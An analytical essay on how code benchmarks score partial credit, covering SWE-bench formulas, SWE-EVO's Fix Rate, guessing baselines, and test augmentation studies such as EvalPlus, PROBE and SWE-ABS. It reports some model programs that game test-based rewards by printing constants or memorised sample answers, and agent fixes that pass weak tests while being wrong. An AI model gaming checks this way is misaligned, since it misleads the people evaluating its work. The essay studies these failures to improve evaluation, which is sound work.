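Here $N_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of tests that pass after the model's change, $N_{\text{retest}}$ is the number that pass with no change, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tests. In the running example, the change that fixes 7 tests and breaks 1 scores (96 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.60, and an empty change scores 0.

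The formula does pool the tests, but it removes the head start. If the model fixes f of F fail-to-pass tests and breaks b pass-to-pass tests, it simplifies to

$$\text{PassRate} = \frac{f - b}{F}$$

so each broken test cancels one fixed test. That sounds fair, but it means that the price of a broken test depends on how many fail-to-pass tests the task has. With 10 of them, one breakage costs 0.10. With one, as on the median SWE-bench task, a single breakage takes a perfect score down to 0, which is the same as cancellation.

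The score also has no lower limit. If a change stops the project in the example task from loading, all 100 tests fail and the PassRate is (0 − 90) / 10 = −9. In an average over tasks, that score would cancel out nine perfect solutions.

*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) avoids this by limiting its score to the range from 0 to 1. Its agents rebuild the source code of existing projects. The number of tests that pass with no source code at all sets the floor, and the number that pass with the original code sets the ceiling:

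$$s = \text{clamp}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{passed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}\right)$$

Measuring the ceiling matters if the original code fails some of its own tests, since a model shouldn't lose credit for those. The limit at 0 keeps one very bad result from distorting the average, but it also gives a change that breaks the project the same score as one that does nothing. In the paper, a score counts only if at least five tests separate the floor from the ceiling, so a typical SWE-bench task, with its single fail-to-pass test, wouldn't qualify.

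Another option is to multiply the two pass rates. For the change that fixes 7 and breaks 1, this gives 0.70 × 89/90, or about 0.69. The product is always between 0 and 1, but here the broken test lowers the score by less than one percentage point. With thousands of pass-to-pass tests, it would barely lower the score at all, even if the broken feature was the one most people use.

None of these prices comes from evidence about how much harm a broken test represents. One way to get at the harm more directly is to make the agent live with its changes. *SWE-CI* (2026) follows a codebase through N rounds of work and combines the scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$ of the successive versions into what it calls EvoScore:

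$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}, \qquad \gamma \geq 1$$

With γ = 1 this is a plain average, and a larger γ gives more weight to later rounds. If one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the first agent's EvoScore is 0.47 and the second's is 0.73. The idea is that code that is hard to build on will cause failures later, including ones that today's pass-to-pass tests can't catch. The choice of γ is a judgement, and a high value makes the score depend mostly on the last few rounds.

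### SWE-EVO and its Fix Rate

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses cancellation. Its 48 tasks come from seven Python projects, and in each one an agent has to take a project from one release to the next. The agent gets the release notes and, by default, the text of any issues or pull requests they link to.

These tasks are much bigger than SWE-bench's. The average reference fix edits about 21 files, and the average task has 874 tests, of which 81.4 are fail-to-pass. Partial credit is also possible on a larger share of tasks, because 81% have at least two fail-to-pass tests, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

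Le and colleagues define the Fix Rate of a task as

$$\text{Fix Rate} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{fail-to-pass tests that pass}}{\text{all fail-to-pass tests}} & \text{if every pass-to-pass test passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and average it over the 48 tasks with equal weight. It equals 1 exactly when the task is resolved, so a model's average Fix Rate can't be lower than the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best model in the OpenHands agent framework, gpt-5.4, resolved 25.00% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of 33.89%.

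Le and colleagues' main example of what the score adds compares two weaker models. In OpenHands, gpt-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both resolved 2.08% of the tasks, but gpt-4.1 had a Fix Rate of 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b had one of 2.08%. Le and colleagues conclude that gpt-4.1 "consistently fixes more failing tests per instance".

I don't think these numbers justify "consistently". One task out of 48 is 2.08%, so each model resolved a single task. The Fix Rate of gpt-oss-120b is also 2.08%, so it got practically no credit on the other 47. The extra 2.57 points for gpt-4.1 equal about 1.2 tasks' worth of partial credit (0.0257 × 48).

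That credit could come from as few as two tasks. If gpt-4.1 scored about 0.62 on each of two tasks and the models tied on the rest, the difference with a rough 95% margin would be 2.6 ± 3.5 points, so there could easily be no real difference. If the same credit came from twelve tasks at about 0.10 each, the margin would be ± 1.3 points and the difference would look real. Readers can't tell which case applies from the averages alone.

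With the second agent framework, SWE-agent, gpt-4.1 was ahead again. Its Fix Rate was 14.79% against the other model's 7.88%, and it resolved five tasks to three. This makes it more likely that gpt-4.1 really is better, but it isn't an independent replication, because both frameworks use the same 48 tasks.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between gpt-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b in OpenHands. The Fix Rate of gpt-5.4 is 31.8 points higher, or about 15.3 tasks' worth of credit. No task can contribute more than 1 to that total, so gpt-5.4 must have done better on at least 16 tasks, while gpt-oss-120b can have done better on one at most. But the strict score already shows this difference, with 12 tasks resolved against 1. Le and colleagues warn against reading much into close rankings, and give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 10.9% for a model that resolves one task.

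The comparison has a second problem, which more tasks wouldn't fix. A Fix Rate of zero can mean that a model fixed nothing, or that it fixed a lot and broke one passing test. With an average of 793 pass-to-pass tests per task, the second case could be common. So gpt-oss-120b may have fixed as many failing tests as gpt-4.1 but broken more passing ones.

Separate rates for the two kinds of test would answer this. Le and colleagues publish a table of them, but it is hard to believe. It gives gpt-oss-120b a fail-to-pass rate of 95.83% and a pass-to-pass rate of 4.17%, which would mean that a model that resolved one task fixed nearly everything and broke nearly everything. In 21 of the table's 22 pairs of figures, the two rates add up to a whole number of forty-eighths (usually 47 or 48 of them), which would be expected if they were parts of one total but not if they were separate pass rates.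 Le and colleagues conclude from the table that models that fix more also break more, but any two figures that have to add up to a fixed total will show that pattern.

Another of their tables gives average results by project. For dask, a library for parallel computing, it lists 2.68% of tasks resolved and a Fix Rate of 1.14%, but under the definition above, the Fix Rate can't be lower than the share of tasks resolved. Le and colleagues plan to release the models' patches, and anyone could then rerun the tests and compute both rates.

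## How near to correct is a program that passes most of its tests?

A program that passes 90% of its tests may need one more line, or it may need a complete rewrite. It could be almost finished and miss one unusual input. It could use a wrong method that happens to work on easy inputs. Or it could make no attempt at the problem and just print the answer that most of the tests expect.

### Three programs with the same score

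Suppose a program must read a list of positive whole numbers and print YES if they can be divided into two groups with equal totals, and NO if they can't. For 1, 2, 3 the answer is YES, because 1 + 2 = 3. An empty list also counts as YES, since both groups total 0.

The nearly finished program works out every total that a group could have, then checks whether half of the overall total is among them:

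```python
def nearly_finished(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    if total % 2 == 1 or max(numbers) > total / 2:
        return "NO"
    sums = {0}
    for n in numbers:
        sums |= {s + n for s in sums}
    return "YES" if total // 2 in sums else "NO"
```

The greedy program goes through the numbers from largest to smallest and adds each one to the group with the smaller total:

```python
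def greedy(numbers):
    a = b = 0
    for n in sorted(numbers, reverse=True):
        if a <= b:
            a += n
        else:
            b += n
    return "YES" if a == b else "NO"
```

The guessing program ignores its input:

```python
def always_yes(numbers):
    return "YES"
```

Each of them passes nine of these ten tests:

| Numbers | Correct answer | Nearly finished | Greedy | Always YES |
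|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 1, 1, 2 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 3, 4, 7 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 1, 2, 3 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 6, 3, 3 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | YES | pass | pass | pass |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | YES | pass | **fail** | pass |
| (empty list) | YES | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 1, 2, 2 | NO | pass | pass | **fail** |

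The nearly finished program crashes on the empty list because Python can't find the maximum of nothing. Replacing `max(numbers)` with `max(numbers, default=0)` fixes it.

The greedy program has no such fix. On 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 it puts the two 3s in different groups and ends with totals of 7 and 5, but the only equal split keeps the 3s together. A programmer would have to replace the loop, which is most of the program, with a search through the possible totals.

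Methods that work only on easy inputs are common, and some of them pass every test. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes a hand check of 50 programs that had passed all the tests in CodeContests, the paper's own set of contest problems. Only 4% gave wrong answers, but another 42% were too slow for their problems' time limits.

Recording which tests passed, rather than only how many, gives more information from the same test run. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses this record in its search for fixes to faulty programs, because two candidates can have the same pass rate but pass different tests. In the example, the record would distinguish all three programs.

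The share of tests passed doesn't always distinguish a nearly correct program from one that always prints YES. Suppose the nearly finished program handled the empty list correctly and lacked only the check for an odd total. On 1, 2, 2 it would round half of 5 down to 2, find that a group can total 2, and print YES. It would then pass and fail exactly the same tests as the program that always prints YES.

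### What would a guess score?

The simplest baseline is the score of a program that always prints the most common expected answer. For a single task, this score is the share of tests that expect that answer. It is 9/10 in the example and would be 1/10 if all ten tests had different answers.

There is a standard way to correct a score for guessing. Suppose a program really solves a fraction k of the tests and guesses on the rest, and its guesses are right at the baseline rate b. Then

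$$\text{share} = k + (1-k)\,b \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\text{share} - b}{1 - b}$$

On a suite with five YES answers and five NO answers, b is 0.5, and a share of 90% becomes (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. On the suite above, b is 0.9, and all three programs get a corrected score of 0. This is a fair description of the evidence even for the nearly finished program, because a share of 90% on that suite gives no reason to think that a program does more than print YES.

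The correction assumes that the unsolved tests have the same mix of answers as the others. A program that crashes on every test would score (0 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −9 on the example suite. CoreCodeBench's formula has the same problem when a change breaks a whole project. If every test expects the same answer, b is 1 and the formula divides by zero, but AlphaCode's rule that a problem must have at least two different outputs removes such tasks. The baseline also slightly overestimates a guesser's score, since a model doesn't know in advance which answer is more common in the hidden tests.

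For these reasons, it may be better to publish the average baseline next to the uncorrected average. If a model passes 60% of tests and the best constant answer passes 35%, readers can judge the gap. The baseline takes almost no computation because it needs only the expected outputs.

Another approach, used in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), is to discard any test that a dummy program passes, so that the dummy scores 0. Agents in this benchmark must rebuild 200 existing programs, each from its executable file and documentation. Discarding these tests makes sense when expected outputs are long and varied, as they often are for command-line tools. It would backfire on a YES/NO problem, because discarding the tests that an "always YES" program passes would leave only the tests with the answer NO, and a program that always prints NO would then score 100%.

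*X-Coder* (2026) gives the closest figures for how often models write such programs for contest problems, though it doesn't report the programs' partial scores. It trains a model on contest problems with the share of tests passed as the reward. A manual check of 700 of the model's programs for LiveCodeBench problems found only 4 that printed a constant or similarly empty guess, even though this reward might be expected to encourage guessing. Another 56 contained memorised copies of the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement.

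That is 60 programs out of 700, or 8.6%, and *X-Coder* concludes that they contribute negligibly to the benchmark results. This is right for the strict score, because 59 of the 60 failed. For partial credit, though, only the failing programs matter. There were 134 of those, and about 44% of them contained one of these tricks.

A program that passes only the sample tests, because it has memorised their answers, gets credit if the benchmark counts those tests in the score. The amount depends on how many other tests are counted. CodeContests averages 1.7 sample tests, 9.4 hidden tests and 192.7 generated tests per problem in its test set. Such a program would score roughly 15% if the benchmark counted only the sample and hidden tests, and less than 1% if it also counted the generated tests.

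### Close to correct, with a score of zero

A low share can be as misleading as a high one. *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018) finds that 15 of 40 small faulty programs pass none of their tests. One of these, bitcount, fails all nine because it never stops running.

A single wrong character can make a program fail most of its tests. To count the 1s in a binary number n, a program can repeatedly replace n with `n & (n - 1)`, which removes the last 1, and count the replacements until n reaches 0. If the code has `^` instead of `&`, n gets stuck at 1 for every positive input, so the program fails every test with a positive input.

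*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes another case, a program that reads its input and computes a value but never prints it. Every test that compares printed output fails. The paper proposes partial credit in stages, first for valid syntax, then for running, then for printing something. A program with a forgotten print statement scores higher this way than by its share of tests passed, but a program that prints nonsense would get at least as much credit.

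### Is failing code still useful to programmers?

*AixBench* argues that code that fails its tests can still help a developer. To find out whether it can, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to rate AI-written code (*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, 2023).

The code came from five models (two versions of CodeGen and three of Codex), and the tasks were 60 HumanEval problems. Each participant rated 12 programs. For each one, they saw the task, its tests, the model's program and a correct reference solution, and answered three questions on five-point scales:

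1. Do the two programs do the same thing? (Participants didn't yet know which one the model had written.)
2. How useful would the model's program be as a starting point?
3. How much effort would it take to turn it into a correct solution?

After excluding three participants for poor-quality responses, Dibia and colleagues had 552 sets of ratings for 290 programs. The average rating was at least "somewhat useful" for 75 of the 77 programs that passed their tests and for 90 of the 213 (42%) that failed. In one example, a program that counts even and odd numbers failed its tests only because it didn't take an absolute value first.

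Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with the rated effort to fix the code and 0.87 with the code's rated accuracy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Its correlation with the test result was about 0.61. Its correlation with edit similarity, which measures how few characters must change to turn the program into the reference solution, was 0.48.

Dibia and colleagues then combined the two measures:

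$$\text{combined} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Here "pass" is the strict score, so a failing program gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, which they describe as 14% stronger than the tests alone. That percentage compares the two correlations. The tests alone account for about 37% of the variation in ratings, and the combined score accounts for about 49%.

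The 42% figure is probably too high for failing code in general. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which test results and text similarity conflicted, including failing programs that looked a lot like the reference solution. Participants also judged the effort with the correct answer in front of them, which makes most bugs look easier to fix, and nobody timed an actual repair. Usefulness and effort may correlate so highly partly because the same person answered both questions, one after the other.

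The study therefore supports giving partial credit, but it does not support basing that credit on the share of tests passed, because it measured correctness only by the strict score.

### How much work is left after every test passes?

Later studies of larger tasks found that code passing every test still needed a lot of work. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Research Update*, a small study of repair time. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

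METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one. For the 4 changes that passed all the human-written tests, the estimate was 26 minutes.

These averages imply that the 11 changes that failed at least one test needed about 48 minutes of work on average. The 4 changes that passed the whole suite needed about 22 minutes less, but their remaining 26 minutes was still a third of the average time that the original developers took. The tests didn't check for most of the remaining problems. All 4 passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and 3 had poor documentation. The failing changes had these problems at similar rates.

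Code that passes a smaller share of its tests can take less time to fix, as two of the study's examples show. In a change to Hypothesis, the agent's code ignored settings that users had registered and failed two of the five test functions, for a share of 60%. METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. In a change to stdlib, METR found the core function correct but estimated 30 minutes of repairs, because the change lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting problems.

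METR calls these estimates very rough. The researchers who made them don't maintain the projects, and very few changes passed the tests. The estimates are better evidence that work remained after the tests passed than of how much remained.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

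METR divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by that 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the automatic tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment.

A rejected change could still be nearly finished, so METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being ready to merge, from 0% to 100%. Counting every change above 80% as a success made little difference to the adjusted results. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the issue.

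The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviews, as a human developer normally would. METR therefore doesn't claim that they couldn't produce acceptable changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may do better. But every change that passed the automatic grader had passed 100% of its tests, so a change with that score can still need work.

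### Does a higher share mean less work?

Neither METR nor Dibia and colleagues compared repair effort between programs that passed different shares of their tests below 100%. Their results can't show whether a program that passes 90% of its tests usually takes less time to finish than one that passes 50%.

Research on automatic program repair gives some indirect evidence. Some repair tools make many small edits to a faulty program, keep the versions that pass more tests, and edit those again. This works best if programs that pass more tests tend to be closer to a full fix. Fast, Le Goues and colleagues call the early results of such searches promising, but they suspect that scores based on a few simple tests are too crude for larger programs and more complex bugs (*Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*).

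Many edits to a program don't change its score. An edit can fix half of a bug and leave the same test failing, so an automated search for repairs gets no sign of progress. De Souza, Le Goues and Camilo-Junior (2018) call these flat stretches plateaus. When they added information about what happens inside the program while the tests run, their search found more repairs. The share of tests passed evidently doesn't measure all progress towards a fix.

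Other researchers try to measure closeness from the code itself. In *A System to Grade Computer Programming Skills using Machine Learning*, Srikant and Aggarwal (2014) argue that counting passed tests gives no insight into a programmer's competence. They train a system to judge how close a program's logic is to that of a correct one. On the equal-groups problem, a good measure of this kind should score the nearly finished program well above the greedy one, and both above the guess.

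The share of tests that a single program passes is weak evidence of how much work it still needs. The share is more useful for comparing models over many tasks, the only use that Yang and colleagues endorse, since even one failed test can imply a fundamental flaw. A direct study would give programmers several failing programs for the same task, with different shares, and time how long each one takes to fix. It would need to include trivial programs, because a program that returns the same answer for every input takes as long to finish as a blank file, even if it passes 90% of the tests.

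## What do missing tests do to partial credit?

A test suite checks only a few of the inputs a program could receive. If no test covers an input the program handles wrongly, neither the strict score nor the share of tests passed reflects the error, and a wrong program can pass the whole suite. Researchers look for such false passes by adding tests to a suite (test augmentation) and running the same programs again. The strict score can then only fall or stay the same, but the share of tests passed can also rise.

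### How EvalPlus adds tests to HumanEval

One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a ChatGPT program that sorts the common elements but then converts them to a Python set, which doesn't keep them in order. The HumanEval inputs printed in the paper don't reveal the mistake, because their common elements are all below 8 and Python normally returns such numbers from a small set in increasing order. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

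Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find inputs like this automatically. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT gets the problem's reference solution, some existing test inputs and an instruction to write more demanding ones. Three versions of this prompt produce about 30 new inputs per problem, called seeds.
2. The tool picks a seed at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. It adds 1 to a whole number or subtracts 1, removes or repeats part of a text, and removes, repeats or alters an item in a list.
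3. The tool discards the new input if it breaks a condition of the problem, such as "n must be positive". Otherwise the input joins the seeds, and later changes can build on it. The tool spends up to an hour per problem on producing 1,000 inputs this way.
4. The tool runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input. A test passes if the outputs agree.

In the seed with two lists of 6, 8, 1, the tool might change the 6 in one list to 7. The common elements are then 1 and 8, and the faulty program still returns them in the wrong order. If the tool instead removes the 8 from one list, the common elements are 1 and 6, and the program returns the right answer. So the number of added tests this program fails depends partly on which random changes the tool makes. This doesn't affect the strict score as long as at least one failing test remains, but it changes the share of tests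 passed.

The reference solutions have to be correct, because they supply all the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original solutions and wrote new ones. One of the 18 was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December. Its programmer had left out a pair of brackets, so the limit of 30 days applied to every month instead of only four. None of the original tests exposed the error.

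The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6, and the median rose from 7 to 982.5. The 9.6 average includes four problems with over 100 random checks each. Without those checks, it is 7.3.

### How far did the strict scores fall?

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions in 2023. The table below shows some of their results when each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The last column gives the fall as a number of problems.

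| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 14.6% | 12.8% | 3 |

About one in seven of GPT-4's passes was false. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 28.9%, is for pass@100 and is relative to the original score. InCoder's drop from 15.9% to 12.2% is a relative fall of 23% but less than 4 percentage points. These models are long out of date, so the results are now better evidence about HumanEval's tests than about what models can do.

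Some rankings changed too. Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval but above it on HumanEval+, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie with ChatGPT to a small lead. SantaCoder overtook InCoder, a model about six times its size.

Most of these ranking changes are too small to mean much. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems out of 164, and SantaCoder leads InCoder by one. The two changes that involve ChatGPT also disappear when Liu and colleagues estimate pass@1 from many random samples per problem. By that estimate, Phind-CodeLlama already led ChatGPT on HumanEval (71.6% to 69.4%), and WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT on both versions of the benchmark. The evidence that HumanEval overstated the models' scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it ranked them wrongly.

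### Why the share can rise when the tests get better

Suppose a program passes p of the C tests in the original suite and q of the m added tests. Its new share is

$$\frac{p+q}{C+m} = \frac{C}{C+m}\cdot\frac{p}{C} \;+\; \frac{m}{C+m}\cdot\frac{q}{m}$$

When missing tests are added, a program's partial-credit score becomes a weighted average of its shares on the old and new tests. The score rises if the program passes a larger share of the new tests than of the old ones. Under strict scoring, where a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, adding tests can lower the score but cannot raise it.

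Here is how two programs for the same problem score before and after someone adds 90 tests to a suite of 10. Nine of the added tests check an unusual case that Program A misses, and most of the rest are easy.

| | Original tests | Added tests | Share before | Share after | Strict before | Strict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 100% | 91% | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 6 of 10 | 88 of 90 | 60% | 94% | 0 | 0 |

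Program B now has the higher share, even though it still fails the same four tests. Those tests made up 40% of the old suite but only 4% of the new one. Someone who knew only Program B's two percentages would think somebody had worked on it until it was nearly finished.

The same can happen to a whole benchmark. For example, a model might pass every test on 70 of 100 tasks and average 40% on the other 30, which gives it a strict accuracy of 70% and a test-case average of 82%. The maintainers then add many tests, most of them easy. The new tests expose bugs in 10 of the 70 programs that had passed, and those programs now score 95% each. On the 30 tasks that the model had already failed, its average rises to 70%. Strict accuracy falls to 60%, but the test-case average rises to 90.5%, even though the model has turned out to be worse than it first looked.

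This can realistically happen with contest problems. If 5 of 10 tests have large inputs, a program that is too slow for them scores 50%. If someone then adds 190 generated tests, all with small inputs, the same program passes 195 of 200, or 97.5%. Most of the tests in CodeContests are generated, and the AlphaCode paper's hand check found slow programs there that had passed every test, so those test suites must have lacked inputs large enough to expose them.

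Because of this asymmetry, strict accuracy is an upper limit on the proportion of programs that are correct, provided the tests never reject a correct program. Each added test can lower that limit but never raise it. In the 2023 comparison, the limit for GPT-4's programs on HumanEval was 88.4%, and the added tests lowered it to 76.2%. The share of tests passed can move in either direction as tests are added. If someone adds 90 tests, Program B's 60% could become anything from 6% to 96%.

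Shares from suites with different tests are therefore not comparable, even if the tasks are the same. The original tests make up about 1.3% of HumanEval+, so a share on that suite is almost entirely a score on EvalPlus's generated inputs. If an old model averaged 80% on HumanEval and a new one averages 85% on HumanEval+, we can't tell from those figures which is better. Liu and colleagues report only strict scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the average share rose or fell.

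To compare two models fairly, researchers need to run both models' programs on the same test suite. This is easy if they saved the old model's programs, because they don't have to query it again. Benchmark maintainers could also report the share of original tests passed and the share of added tests passed separately.

### More tests, or better-aimed ones?

A large test suite isn't necessarily thorough, because a thousand tests can all miss the same error. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a program that expands a range such as "3-6" into the list 3, 4, 5, 6. The program handles ordinary ranges and gives a clear error for a reversed one, but on "1-2-3" it crashes with an obscure message. If the suite tested only ordinary ranges, the program would score 100% whether there were ten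 tests or a thousand.

Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether the number of tests or their source matters more. One model wrote code for small tasks from a short, informal request, and a second model wrote tests for that code under two conditions. In one, it received only the same request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also received a list of the rules the code should follow, and wrote one test per rule. Both conditions used the same number of tests. Haeri and Ghelichi used a separate test suite, which no model was given, to determine which programs were wrong.

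Giving the tester the rules made most of the difference. In one comparison with 30 faulty programs, tests written from a list of rules caught all 30, and tests written from the same rules in paragraph form caught 27. A tester that planned its cases carefully but had no rules caught 2. Doubling the number of tests written without the rules barely helped, and combining eight such suites still left a large gap.

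These tasks favour tests written from rules, since Haeri and Ghelichi chose most of them for edge cases that the request leaves out. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the rules made no difference. The gap was even larger on six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN. On those tasks, tests written from rules caught every faulty program, while the other tests caught 32%.

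EvalPlus found many errors with generated inputs, but it relied on a reference solution for each problem. ChatGPT could read that solution when it wrote the seed inputs, and the same solution supplied the right answers. Liu and colleagues also found that about 16 selected tests per problem lowered the scores almost as much as all 764. Because EvalPlus discards inputs that a problem's conditions rule out, it can't detect code that fails to check for them, however many tests it generates.

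Sometimes the suite already has the right input but checks too little of the output. In one SWE-bench task from Django, a framework for websites, looping over a list of results should produce "page" objects. The test converts each page to a plain list and compares the contents, so code that returns plain lists also passes. The fix is to make that test stricter, not to add another. This can lower a program's share of tests passed but can't raise it, because the number of tests stays the same and any program that failed the old test also fails the stricter one.

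### Wrong changes that pass on SWE-bench

The developers whose tests SWE-bench uses wrote them to check their own fix, and the tests often don't rule out a different, wrong one.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from seaborn, a plotting library. The issue was about fitting a curve to data with missing values, and the pull request's test had missing values in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a change that removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. The change passes the test but fails when a value is missing only from x.

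*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A Django issue called for a new output format in `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that formatting before turning a web address into a link. The reference fix updates both functions. ByteDance's Trae agent updated only `escape()`, and the pull request's test checks only that function.

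In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 changes by SWE-agent, running GPT-4, that had passed all their tests, and compared them by hand with the reference fixes. They blamed weak tests for 78 of the passes. Of those 78 changes, 32 were wrong fixes, 37 were incomplete and 9 edited different files or functions from the reference.

Their best-known figure is a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for less than half of it. The fall also includes 82 tasks whose issue text or comments gave away the solution, and 35 changes that the researchers left out because the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. With those 35 already left out, removing only the 78 weakly tested changes would lower the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

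Comparison by hand can also go wrong. One of their examples of an incorrect fix is a change to Django that reverses a dictionary's keys, while the reference fix reverses "the entire dictionary". But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so on this description the two fixes should behave the same.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's existing test files, not only those the pull request edited, on the accepted changes from three agents. On average, 7.8% of those changes failed. This is strong evidence of real errors, because the projects' developers wrote the tests and nobody designed them to catch AI models.

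Wang, Pradel and Liu then had a model write tests that would pass on either the reference fix or the agent's change and fail on the other. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted changes. But code can behave differently from the reference and still be acceptable. The researchers examined 77 of these changes and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted changes are incorrect.

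### Tests written to catch wrong fixes

Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE, looks for the gaps in a suite before it adds anything:

1. It makes small changes to the reference fix that should break it, such as reversing a condition. A language model writes some of these faulty versions, and fixed rules produce the others.
2. It runs the original tests on each version. If a faulty version passes them all, the suite has a gap.
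3. A language model writes a test that the reference fix should pass and the faulty version should fail.
4. The tool rewrites the reference fix without changing what it does, for instance by renaming its variables. It discards any new test that the rewritten code fails, because such a test depends on how the code looks.

In the Django example, one faulty version had a different `urlize()` and still passed every original test, so the tool wrote a test that runs both functions. Trae's change fails that new test.

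Li and colleagues found at least one faulty version that passed the original tests for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%. Some of these versions may be correct, and the model that wrote most of them could read the tests they had to pass. A more cautious count is the 211 tasks for which PROBE produced usable tests. On those tasks, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in and around the fix. With the new tests, the average was still only 51.6%.

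In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also write tests against deliberately faulty fixes, but they first add tests for relevant lines that no test runs. This table compares the results. The first is for the full SWE-bench, and the rest are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Study | Accepted changes checked | Overturned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, by hand | 251 from one agent | 78 | 31% |
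| Wang, Pradel and Liu, all project tests | All from three agents | Not given as a count | 7.8% |
| *UTBoost*, added tests | 584 on the 26 tasks where it found a gap | 92 | 16% |
| *SWE-ABS*, added tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues, added tests | About 3,850 from 10 agents | 329 | 8.5% |

The rates have different denominators. The *UTBoost* rate covers only tasks where the tool had found something wrong, so it would be much lower over all 500 tasks.

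*UTBoost* is also known for a larger figure, 345 overturned changes across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite. That total includes changes overturned by fixing the software that reads the test logs. The old version misread results spread over two lines, and in one Django task it failed to read 55 pass-to-pass tests correctly. A test whose result the grader can't read is effectively missing, even though it ran. The corrected version alone showed that 79 accepted changes on SWE-bench Verified had failed.

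### How much do the added tests agree?

Five agents appear in both the *SWE-ABS* and PROBE results with the same original scores, so their changes show how much depends on who strengthens the tests:

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
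| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

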